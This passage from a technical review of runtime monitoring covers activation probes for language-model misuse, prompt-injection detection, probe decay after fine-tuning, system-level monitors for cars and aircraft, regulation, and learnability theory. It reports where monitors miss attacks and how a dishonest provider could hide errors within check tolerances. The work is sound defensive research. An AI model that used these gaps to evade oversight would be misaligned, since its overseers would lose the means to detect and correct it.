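The attention probe and the mean did well, as did a version that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight, but the last token alone did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a reader often needs the entire conversation to judge the stakes, whereas an attack hidden in a code repository may occupy one line. Engineers therefore have to choose a pooling method that suits the hazard and the length of the input.

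GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on telltale words such as "trivial", and a probe trained on them might have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. The team had GPT-4o write more varied examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

On six other collections of conversations, the probes' AUC was similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 430 correct alarms and 990 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommend probes as a first filter.

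GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team discarded those it found ambiguous, so live traffic would probably be harder. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the remaining labels. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting to the training data noticeably improved the probe, and with more it outperformed a Llama-3.3-70B monitor that relied only on written instructions.

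### More computation for doubtful cases

A cascade normally needs a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead extend the probe itself with optional terms. Their classifier starts with a linear probe on the average activations z, then adds squares, cubes and higher powers of other weighted sums:

s = b + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·z)² + Σᵣ μᵣ (vᵣ·z)³ + …

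The higher terms can detect combinations of signals, while a linear probe can only add the signals together. With u = (1, 1), for example, the square expands to z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². If one neuron responds to explosives and the other to requests for instructions, the product z₁z₂ is large only when both are strongly active.

Training adds one power at a time and freezes the terms already learned, so the classifier works wherever the calculation stops. At runtime, the monitor computes the linear score and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again, up to the fifth power. On Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, this procedure often matched the full calculation while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

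The gain in accuracy was small. Oldfield and colleagues tested four models on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The full classifier scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe on a 100-point scale.

Changing the test data affected scores far more than changing the classifier. The linear probe on Gemma 3 scored 97.8 on held-out prompts from the training collection but 88.0 on the separate test set. The full classifier fell by almost the same amount, from 98.3 to 88.9, so its extra terms did little to help it generalise.

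### Rules over several signals

People can also specify the combinations themselves. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a detector for 23 simple signals, such as making a threat, discussing taxes or telling someone to click a link. Engineers then write rules that combine them:

- Tax scam: threaten AND taxation.
- Phishing: create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information).

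The first rule flags a conversation about taxes only if it also contains a threat. When the rule fires, an auditor can see which tokens produced each signal. Engineers can rewrite a rule without retraining anything, as long as the new version uses only signals the detector can already identify.

To collect training data for a signal, the program prompts the language model to think about the concept while revising a sentence that expresses it. The program records the attention output of several neighbouring layers, and a small recurrent network learns to assign each token a probability for every signal. In the experiments, a signal counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation.

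GAVEL detected nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with an average balanced accuracy of 96%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations accepted. GAVEL raised almost no false alarms, so the 96% average corresponds to a detection rate of about 92%. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories reached a balanced accuracy of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The comparison suggests that dividing a broad hazard into simpler signals reduces false alarms. GAVEL slowed the model by about 0.6%, or 0.21 milliseconds per token.

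Results on other people's data were less consistent. The false-positive rate was at most 2% on harmless conversations that the developers generated to resemble each kind of misuse, and 0.8% on a set of everyday dialogues. On UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it was 8.8%. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the developers' test conversations, which may have made that test easier. The rules may also combine unrelated signals from distant parts of a long conversation.

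### From a score to an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold score for raising an alarm, and a threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. Gao tested this by setting thresholds for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, then applying them unchanged to new data.

Gao took safe cases that were not used in training, recorded the highest score for each, and sorted the results. Placing the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 such scores, for example, leaves four above it, a false-positive rate of 4% in the sample. The true rate could be higher because 100 cases are only a sample, but a standard formula gives an upper limit of 8.9% with 95% confidence. Placing the threshold at the sixth-highest score would have pushed that limit above the 10% budget.

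With too few safe cases, no threshold qualifies. The strictest threshold this method can choose is the highest of the m safe scores. The chance that more than a share α of all safe cases would score higher than that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Reducing that chance to 5% or less takes 59 safe cases when α is 5%, and 29 when α is 10%.

The unit of counting matters too, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. If each step of a safe task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Gao therefore sets budgets for whole tasks. The results for monitors that used only activations were:

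| What the monitor had to predict | False-positive and detection rates, 5% budget | False-positive and detection rates, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 1.0% and 50.0% | 2.0% and 64.6% |
| The model will refuse a request | 1.8% and 71.9% | 8.7% and 77.8% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions | 0.0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
| An agent will fail a task in a web browser | no threshold | no threshold |

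On the high-stakes data, which came from McKenzie and colleagues' study, the false-positive rate stayed well below the budget, so a less cautious threshold might have detected more. The web-browser data had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold, too few for either budget.

In the test with planted instructions, an attacker had hidden commands in the data that one of the agent's tools returned. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced them in 14 of 75 cases (19%). If the new data had resembled the data used to set the threshold, the chance of a result at least that bad would have been 0.17%, so the two sets almost certainly differed.

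A variant of this monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 92% on individual attempts. At the threshold for the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than an operator could handle. The experiment is small, with two fewer attack cases than the minimum Gao had set, and covers only one 7-billion-parameter agent, but it is still a clear example of a monitor with a high AUC that doesn't provide a usable alarm.

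Gao also compared the probes with monitors that saw only text. For high-stakes conversations and a 5% budget, adding activations to a word-based monitor raised its detection rate from 38% to 64%. For planted instructions, activations brought no improvement over the text-based monitor, which used a larger language model. A model computes its activations from its full input, so they cannot contain information that the input lacks. A sufficiently powerful text classifier could therefore do equally well, and the probe's advantage is that it needs less data or computation.

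### When the model changes

Companies update their models, but a probe is fitted to the activations of the version it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the same probes on the changed models. The probes covered four properties at six layers.

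Some updates quantized the model to fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Tests | AUC fell by at least 5 points | AUC fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8- or 4-bit quantization | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
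| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, so the activations stay close to the original ones, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the computation. Probes for personal data degraded most, falling by at least 5 points in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals.

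Across all updates, the typical high-stakes probe lost only 1.4 points of AUC, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

In the cases that Duan examined, fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, a probe that uses only the first of two activations will fail if the updated model represents the same property in the second.

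An easier repair needs no new labels. The engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones. In the example, the matrix would swap the two numbers. The monitor then applies the old probe to the converted activations. Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, update, property, layer and training run. Of these, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met Duan's standard for success: regain half of the lost AUC or rise above 70%. That standard is lenient, but the probes for personal data and harmful prompts returned almost to their original AUC.

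The repair requires activations from both versions, so a company must keep the old model long enough to collect them. AUC also doesn't show whether the old threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate, so engineers would have to measure that rate again. Duan recommends retesting every probe after fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantization. Larger models may behave differently.

### Errors a probe is not trained to detect

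A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The Gemini probes are trained to detect cyberattacks, so they could give a low score to a request for help with a chemical weapon even if they are working correctly. GAVEL is limited in the same way by its rules. Its detector may recognise every signal in a new kind of scam, but the monitor raises no alarm unless someone has written a rule for that combination of signals.

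A low score also does not mean that the layer computed its activations correctly. In the three-token example, the second token had activations (4, 1) and a score of 6. If a hardware fault changed those activations to (4, 2), the score would fall to 5, and the probe that takes the maximum would still raise its alarm. A fault that changed another token's activations from (1, 5) to (1, 4) would not change that probe's score.

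A probe also cannot detect faults in layers after the one it reads. In Llama-3.3-70B, the remaining 49 layers run after layer 31, so a fault in them while the model reads a prompt cannot affect how a layer-31 probe classifies that prompt. The probe can correctly classify the request as harmless, and the model can still give a corrupted answer.

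## Monitoring inputs, outputs and the whole system instead

Many safety engineers think hidden layers are the wrong place to detect danger. A car does harm by hitting something, so engineers can require it, for example, to stay at least 30 centimetres from every wall. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for a single neuron. Dario and colleagues, who study aircraft landing, argue that rules about neuron values are opaque and reveal little about whether the system is safe.

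A monitor of the whole system can also catch failures with different causes. If a car drifts towards a wall, a monitor that measures the distance raises an alarm whether a chip flipped a bit, dirt covered the camera or the network gave a wrong output for an unfamiliar corner. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, a standard for car makers, likewise defines the risk as unsafe vehicle behaviour. The causes it lists are inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI.

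This kind of monitor needs no access to weights or activations, so engineers can keep it when they replace the network. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes a basic design that records only a model's inputs and predictions.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, describes how to decide where to place monitors. Engineers first write down the system's requirements, then list the points where bad data could break one of them. These include sensor inputs, final outputs, and places where one network's output becomes another network's input. Monitoring every requirement at every point would use too many resources, so engineers place monitors only where they have identified a threat. On this view, transitions between components matter more than transitions between layers.

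### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues used a simple simulation to show that an unfamiliar situation is not always dangerous. They trained a small network under one set of conditions to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted a run as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps.

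Under many of the new conditions, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, yet the network kept the pole upright. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did more harm. A monitor that stopped the cart whenever its movements looked unfamiliar would have interrupted many safe runs.

Even when the network makes an error, the rest of the system may compensate for it. If a steering network misjudges one image by a degree, the car barely moves before the next image lets the network correct the mistake.

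A familiar input can also be unsafe. The network may get it wrong, or a car may correctly recognise a wall but be going too fast to stop.

### Predicting a collision

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that ignores familiarity and predicts whether the system will break a safety requirement. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measurements over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For a car, the requirement is that its distance to every obstacle always exceeds a limit c during the next few steps. The robustness value ρ measures by how much the car meets it:

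ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle during those steps) − c

If c is 0.3 metres and the car's predicted distances to the nearest wall are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 metres, ρ is 0.15 metres. A negative ρ would mean the car breaks the requirement.

The monitor works as follows:

1. A prediction network reads the car's position, speed and heading over the last five steps and predicts the next five.
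2. The program calculates ρ for the predicted path.
3. It raises an alarm if ρ is smaller than a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the path in the example triggers an alarm.
4. Five steps later, the program calculates the true ρ and records how far the prediction was too optimistic.
5. It uses the recorded errors to update the margin.
6. It saves the cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional prediction network on each group. From then on, it uses the network whose training cases best match the car's recent path.

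The method for updating the margin is called adaptive conformal prediction. The program sets the margin so that a share δₜ of the recorded errors exceed it, and adjusts that share after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With the chosen settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error above the margin lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin. Each error within it raises δₜ by 0.0005. The changes balance when one error in ten exceeds the margin, so the margin covers about 90% of errors in the long run, however much conditions change.

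This guarantee applies only to average coverage. After T steps, coverage can fall short of 90% by up to 21/T, so a run of 200 steps, the maximum in one of the experiments, is guaranteed only 79.5% coverage. The uncovered errors could also all occur at sharp corners, where they matter most.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars, each steered by a small neural network. The first was an F1Tenth car, a small autonomous racer, which drove around a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser distance readings. They removed some of the readings or added noise to create unfamiliar conditions. The second was a race car on a two-lane track. Its network was trained with one other vehicle on the road and then tested with up to five.

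Each entry in the table gives the detection rate, followed by the share of alarms that were correct:

| Situation | Prediction alone | With adaptive margin | With margin and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, familiar conditions | 40%, 93% | 90%, 56% | not applicable |
| Small car, five readings missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, strongest noise | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
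| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

An earlier method detected 45% of the violations when readings were missing and 77% when there were five other vehicles. Its guarantee holds only if conditions change by a limited amount.

The margin alone helped little when readings were missing. The extra training solved that problem, but it used runs with the same kind of fault. The 94% therefore applies to faults of a kind the monitor was trained on, and 56% is a better estimate for a new kind. With five other vehicles, about 40% of alarms were false even after the extra training.

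The experiments also assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. In a real car, a neural network may have to find the obstacles. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor calculates a safe distance to everything else and raises no alarm. Engineers who monitor the whole system still need a way to detect perception failures.

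### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In an experiment from April 2026, Dario and colleagues monitored a perception network that finds the runway in a camera image so that the aircraft can work out its position. They combined three monitors, each checking something different.

The operational design domain monitor uses sensors other than the image to check whether the aircraft is in the conditions that its engineers designed for. In the experiment, it checked six numbers: the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and lateral angles of the approach, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The domain's full definition also requires clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather information.

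The out-of-distribution monitor checks only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Dario and colleagues exclude activations from this monitor because an unusual activation could come from a strange image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and engineers could not tell which.

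The out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network has made a mistake. Here it was a box monitor that recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for correct detections in training. This monitor can only check an image after the network has run, while the others can reject an image beforehand.

The network was a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed it too inaccurately, which happened on 20.2% of the test images.

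Dario and colleagues judged all three monitors by the same three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong images gives the detection rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of right images gives the false-positive rate:

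| Monitors | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Last layer | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and image statistics | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Design domain and last layer | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested did only slightly better than rejecting images at random. They rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was also almost as likely to be wrong on images that passed both of the monitors outside it as on the full set. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their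 separate gains.

The design domain monitor is also justified because engineers who have tested an aircraft only within certain angles have no evidence that it is safe outside them, even if the network works there.

In another test, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. The monitor using image statistics detected most errors, but largely because it rejected nearly everything. With the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. They consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. Under medium frosted blur, the same monitor caught only 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct detections.

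The last-layer monitor did poorly on noise. At the mildest level, it rejected 12% of the wrong results and 17% of the right ones. One likely reason is that it examines the activations behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when the network reports none.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

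### Handing control to a simpler system

In runtime assurance, when the monitor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control from the neural network to a simpler controller that engineers can analyse fully. Engineers can then use a network that is too complex to verify, provided that the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller work.

He and Schumann (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components*, designed such a system for an aircraft taxiing along a runway and tried it in a flight simulator. A network reads images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. An ordinary controller uses the estimates to steer the front wheel. A monitor called R2U2 checks rules such as these:

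- While taxiing, the aircraft moves at less than 5 metres per second and never backwards.
- The heading estimate stays between −10 and 10 degrees, apart from lapses shorter than 2 seconds.
- No more than three lapses occur within 20 seconds.
- The aircraft reaches the end of the runway within four to five minutes.

The monitor's thresholds come from a statistical analysis of simulated runs. The analysis maps the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stays within a chosen distance of the centreline, such as 40 feet.

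If an important rule fails, the switch can change to dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and direction. The system can also stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. He and Schumann demonstrate the design but give no detection rates, so their paper doesn't show how reliable the design is.

The switch also has to act early enough. An alarm prevents harm only if

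detection time + switching time + recovery time < time until harm

An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second and takes 14 seconds to get 40 feet from the centreline. A monitor that raises an alarm after 2 seconds leaves 12 seconds to brake. At 70 metres per second, a plausible landing speed for an airliner, the same error takes the aircraft 40 feet off the centreline in one second. The same monitor would raise its alarm a second too late, even with the same detection rate.

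Waiting for an error to persist reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Predicting further ahead gives more time, though the predictions become less certain. The monitor that Lin and colleagues tested predicted five steps ahead and, with extra training, raised its alarms an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps before the violation, close to its maximum. That warning is useful only if the car can stop or turn within those steps.

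The right fallback depends on the system. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to land has to climb away and try again, which takes longer and carries its own risks. A monitor with a high false-positive rate would trigger such manoeuvres often. The fallback also should not rely on the part that failed. Dead reckoning is suitable when the camera network fails because it does not use the camera.

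### What official texts require

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A company seeking approval should design its system to:

- indicate how confident it is in each output;
- monitor whether inputs stay within the design domain, in both range and distribution;
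- monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level.

The company should also record the results of this monitoring, along with enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs after an accident. For airborne systems, the recording should be on a memory device that can survive a crash.

None of these objectives mentions hidden layers. EASA lists pictures of activations as a way to explain an image network's output to engineers and investigators, but not as a runtime check. A company could still use activations to meet the objectives, for example by deriving the confidence indication from the distance between an input's activations and those from the training data. The concept paper is also not binding, and its foreword describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance.

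The EU AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems are broader. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, notice anomalies and stop it. Article 15 requires robustness against errors and faults, and names backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. These articles do not require checks on internal layers either, and they do not prescribe a monitoring method.

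In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through EASA's own rules. The agency responded on 10 November 2025 by publishing a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

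Standards bodies have begun to cover runtime monitoring too. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) deals with declines in performance that occur without an attack.

### The case for internal signals

Researchers who monitor hidden layers reply that an output can look normal until it is too late to prevent harm. A network that misclassifies a scooter as a car still returns a permitted class, and the vehicle's movements may look safe until the scooter turns. For other failures, no sensor measures how close the harm is, the way a sensor can measure the distance to a wall. For example, a language model may write code with a security flaw that causes harm months later.

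Internal signals can also give earlier warning, but how much earlier depends on the system. A camera network that processes ten images per second takes at most a tenth of a second to turn an image into an output, so checking a middle layer saves almost no time. The gain would be larger if activations became unusual several images before the output went wrong. The landing experiment could not test this because it treated every image separately. In a language model, a probe can check the activations from the whole prompt before the model writes its first word, so an operator can block a dangerous answer before anyone sees it.

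The landing experiment does compare monitors on the same errors. On ordinary test images, the last-layer monitor detected about as many errors as either of the other monitors, with less than half their false-positive rate. Adding it to the design domain monitor also produced fewer false alarms than adding the image statistics, at the same detection rate. This is the best support in the experiment for looking inside the network, but it covers only one network and a layer right next to the output, so it isn't evidence that monitoring earlier layers would help.

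Gao's tests on language models also gave mixed results. Using activations worked better than using the text alone for detecting high-stakes conversations, but not for detecting planted instructions.

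## What passing every check would and would not show

If a monitor runs exact execution checks on every layer of a network and raises no alarm, a short proof shows that the final output is the one the weights specify. Passing resemblance or property checks at every layer gives no such guarantee about the output unless engineers have proved how each layer's condition follows from the previous layer's.

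### From single layers to the whole run

Let aₖ be the activations that the weights specify after layer k, and rₖ the activations that the machine actually produced. Assume that the run starts from the right input, that each layer receives the previous layer's output, and that each layer computes its transition exactly. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, r₀ = a₀, because both are the input.
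2. If rₖ₋₁ = aₖ₋₁, then rₖ = gₖ(rₖ₋₁) = gₖ(aₖ₋₁) = aₖ.

Repeating the second step shows that the equality holds through all L layers, so the final output is f(x). In the small network, one check confirms that the first layer turned (2, 1) into (1, 5), and another confirms that the second layer turned (1, 5) into (6, 4), so (6, 4) is the specified output for (2, 1).

Linked cryptographic proofs use shared commitments to secure the second assumption. In a language model, the checks must also cover the key-value cache, which later steps use as input, and the software that picks each token, where Claude's sorting fault arose. Because each token becomes part of the next input, the same induction then extends to the whole answer.

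Checks that rely on random numbers, such as Freivalds' test, can miss an error, but adding layers does not make a wrong run more likely to pass. A wrong run contains at least one wrong transition, and it passes every check only if the check on that transition misses the error. If each check misses a wrong transition with a probability of at most one in two billion, a wrong run passes them all with at most that probability.

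### A correct run with a wrong answer

The proof shows that the network computed the function its weights define, but not that this function gives correct answers. A network that misreads a digit can therefore pass every execution check.

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying example from networks for visual prostheses, which stimulate the retina or the visual cortex to give blind people some sight. Such a network turns a camera image into electrical pulses for each electrode. Each pulse has two phases of equal length, and both must fit into the time before the next pulse starts. At 100 pulses per second that time is 10 milliseconds, so a phase of 6 milliseconds is impossible because the whole pulse would take 12.

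In simulation, trained networks produced such impossible pulses and others that exceeded the safe limit on electric charge. One retinal network broke these two limits more than 500,000 times. Its developers had trained it to reproduce images well, without explicit safety limits, so these outputs were exactly what its weights specified. A check that compares 2p with 1000/f would catch every impossible pulse. Device makers typically rely on firmware to reduce or drop unsafe pulses.

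### Errors within the tolerance

The induction requires exact results, but many execution checks accept a rounding error. Suppose each check allows every activation to differ by up to e from the correct result for the input that the layer received. Let dₖ be the largest difference between any activation in the actual run and its counterpart in the exact run after layer k. If a layer can magnify an existing difference by a factor of at most K, then

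dₖ ≤ K dₖ₋₁ + e

The run starts with no difference, so after L layers

d_L ≤ e (1 + K + K² + … + Kᴸ⁻¹)

For 80 layers and e = 0.001, the bound depends enormously on K:

| K | Largest possible error in the output |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 1.1 | about 20 |
| 1.2 | about 11,000 |

Engineers will rarely be able to prove that K is below 1 for a transformer block, because errors tend to persist in the residual stream.

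The total error reaches the bound only if every layer errs by the full amount, in the direction that later layers magnify most. The small network's second layer computes a + b and b − a. If a and b are both too high by 0.1, the first output is too high by 0.2, so K is 2. If only one is wrong by 0.1, neither output is wrong by more than 0.1. Rounding errors also vary in sign and partly cancel. With K = 1, 80 random errors of 0.001 typically add up to about 0.009, compared with 0.08 in the worst case.

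Even an error of 0.08 can matter when a language model picks a token. If each token's score can be wrong by that much, the right token is certain to be picked only if its score leads by more than 0.16. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" and "have" in the first run give a lead of only 0.125, so the bound doesn't guarantee which of the two the model picks.

A dishonest provider can choose errors that all push the output the same way, so the worst case is what matters for fraud. Recomputing each layer from its recorded input, as FlashProve-Next does for the pieces it samples, limits the error in each layer but does not measure the error accumulated across layers. Requiring the recomputed output to match bit for bit avoids the problem by making e zero.

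### No specification for hidden layers

An execution check can compare any hidden activation with the value that the weights specify. Nobody can say what most hidden activations should be without referring to the weights. Someone who can label a photograph "scooter" still can't write down the thousands of numbers that a middle layer should produce for it.

Training does not supply these numbers either, because it usually corrects only the final output. Two networks can compute the same function with different activations. If we swap the two neurons in the small network's first layer, the rows of its matrix become (2, 1) and (1, −1). We then swap the columns of the second matrix to match. The input (2, 1) now produces the activations (5, 1) instead of (1, 5), but the output is still (6, 4), so neither pair of activations is better.

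A resemblance check uses a region around the training activations in place of the missing specification. To repeat the induction, engineers would have to show that every point in each layer's region leads into the next layer's region, and that every point in the last region leads to a right answer. The second condition fails in practice, since the on-off monitor for digits accepted many of the network's wrong answers.

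Monitoring more layers catches more errors only if the monitors miss different ones. Suppose ten monitors each miss half of the errors. If their misses are independent, about 0.1% of errors get past all ten, but if they all miss the same half, 50% do. Unless engineers measure this overlap, they can't tell how much passing all ten checks lowers the chance of an error. Each added monitor also adds its own false alarms.

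Property checks compose when engineers have proved the links between them, as in the inductive invariants that Kolárik and colleagues search for. Most monitored properties have no proven links, so a probe's result on one layer implies nothing about the next.

### Different inputs with the same activations

A layer can also turn different inputs into identical activations. In the small network, the input (1, 3) gives the sums −2 and 5, and the input (0, 5) gives −5 and 5. ReLU replaces both negative numbers with zero, so both inputs produce the activations (0, 5).

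Suppose (1, 3) is an ordinary input and (0, 5) is unfamiliar. A monitor on the input can tell them apart, but one on the first layer or any later layer cannot. For any monitor m that reads the first layer,

g₁(x) = g₁(x′) ⟹ m(g₁(x)) = m(g₁(x′))

Every later layer starts from the same numbers in both runs and so produces the same results. Checking whether neighbouring layers fit together does not distinguish them, because each pair of layers also has the same values in both. Execution checks correctly pass both runs.

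Networks have to discard some information to be useful. A network that recognises stop signs in any light has to treat bright and dark images alike. If its training data contained no scooters, the network may also discard the details that distinguish a scooter from a car. Different inputs probably rarely produce exactly the same activations in large transformers, whose residual stream carries earlier information forward. But a difference that survives only as a tiny change in the activations is of little use to a monitor that has to tolerate ordinary variation.

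### When a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector trained only on familiar inputs can work at all. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its simplest version, a share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, and the detector's overall error is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

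Here R_in is the false-positive rate, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if a single training method approaches the lowest possible error in all of them as it gets more data.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally not learnable if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones are completely black. If 1% of all images are unfamiliar, accepting the black ones causes errors on 0.4% of images, while rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all images are unfamiliar, accepting the black ones causes errors on 20% and rejecting them on 5%, so rejecting is better. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can learn which rule to use.

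An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also covers data without overlap. Detection can still be impossible to learn under three assumptions:

- The available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks generally meet this condition.
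- For every input, at least one available detector rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

For fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because there are so many possible images. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. With a single familiar class, the theorem for finite inputs also requires the available detectors to include almost every possible way of dividing those inputs.

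The positive results need narrower assumptions. With a finite number of familiar data distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can come close to the lowest error on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that may occur. Fang and colleagues say this can hold for images that differ clearly in content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere. That fits the benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues, in which detection rates depended heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images.

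Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples needed depend on the data instead of fixing a limit in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many ways to divide the two kinds of input.

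Detection does become learnable if a gap of more than a known distance τ separates the two kinds of data, or if either kind varies smoothly enough. With a gap, their method accepts every input within τ of a training example. Take the four training points from the section on boxes, (0, 2), (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 6), and let τ be 1.5. The detector accepts (1, 5), which is 1 away from (1, 4), and rejects (0, 6) and (3, 2). Because the gap is wider than τ, the method never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decrease as the training data fill the familiar region.

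This justifies nearest-neighbour detectors in theory, but engineers need to know τ and have enough examples to fill the familiar region, which is hard in a layer with many neurons. The gap must also exist in the layer that the monitor reads, and the example with (1, 3) and (0, 5) shows that a layer can remove it.

### Detecting altered inputs is almost as hard as classifying them

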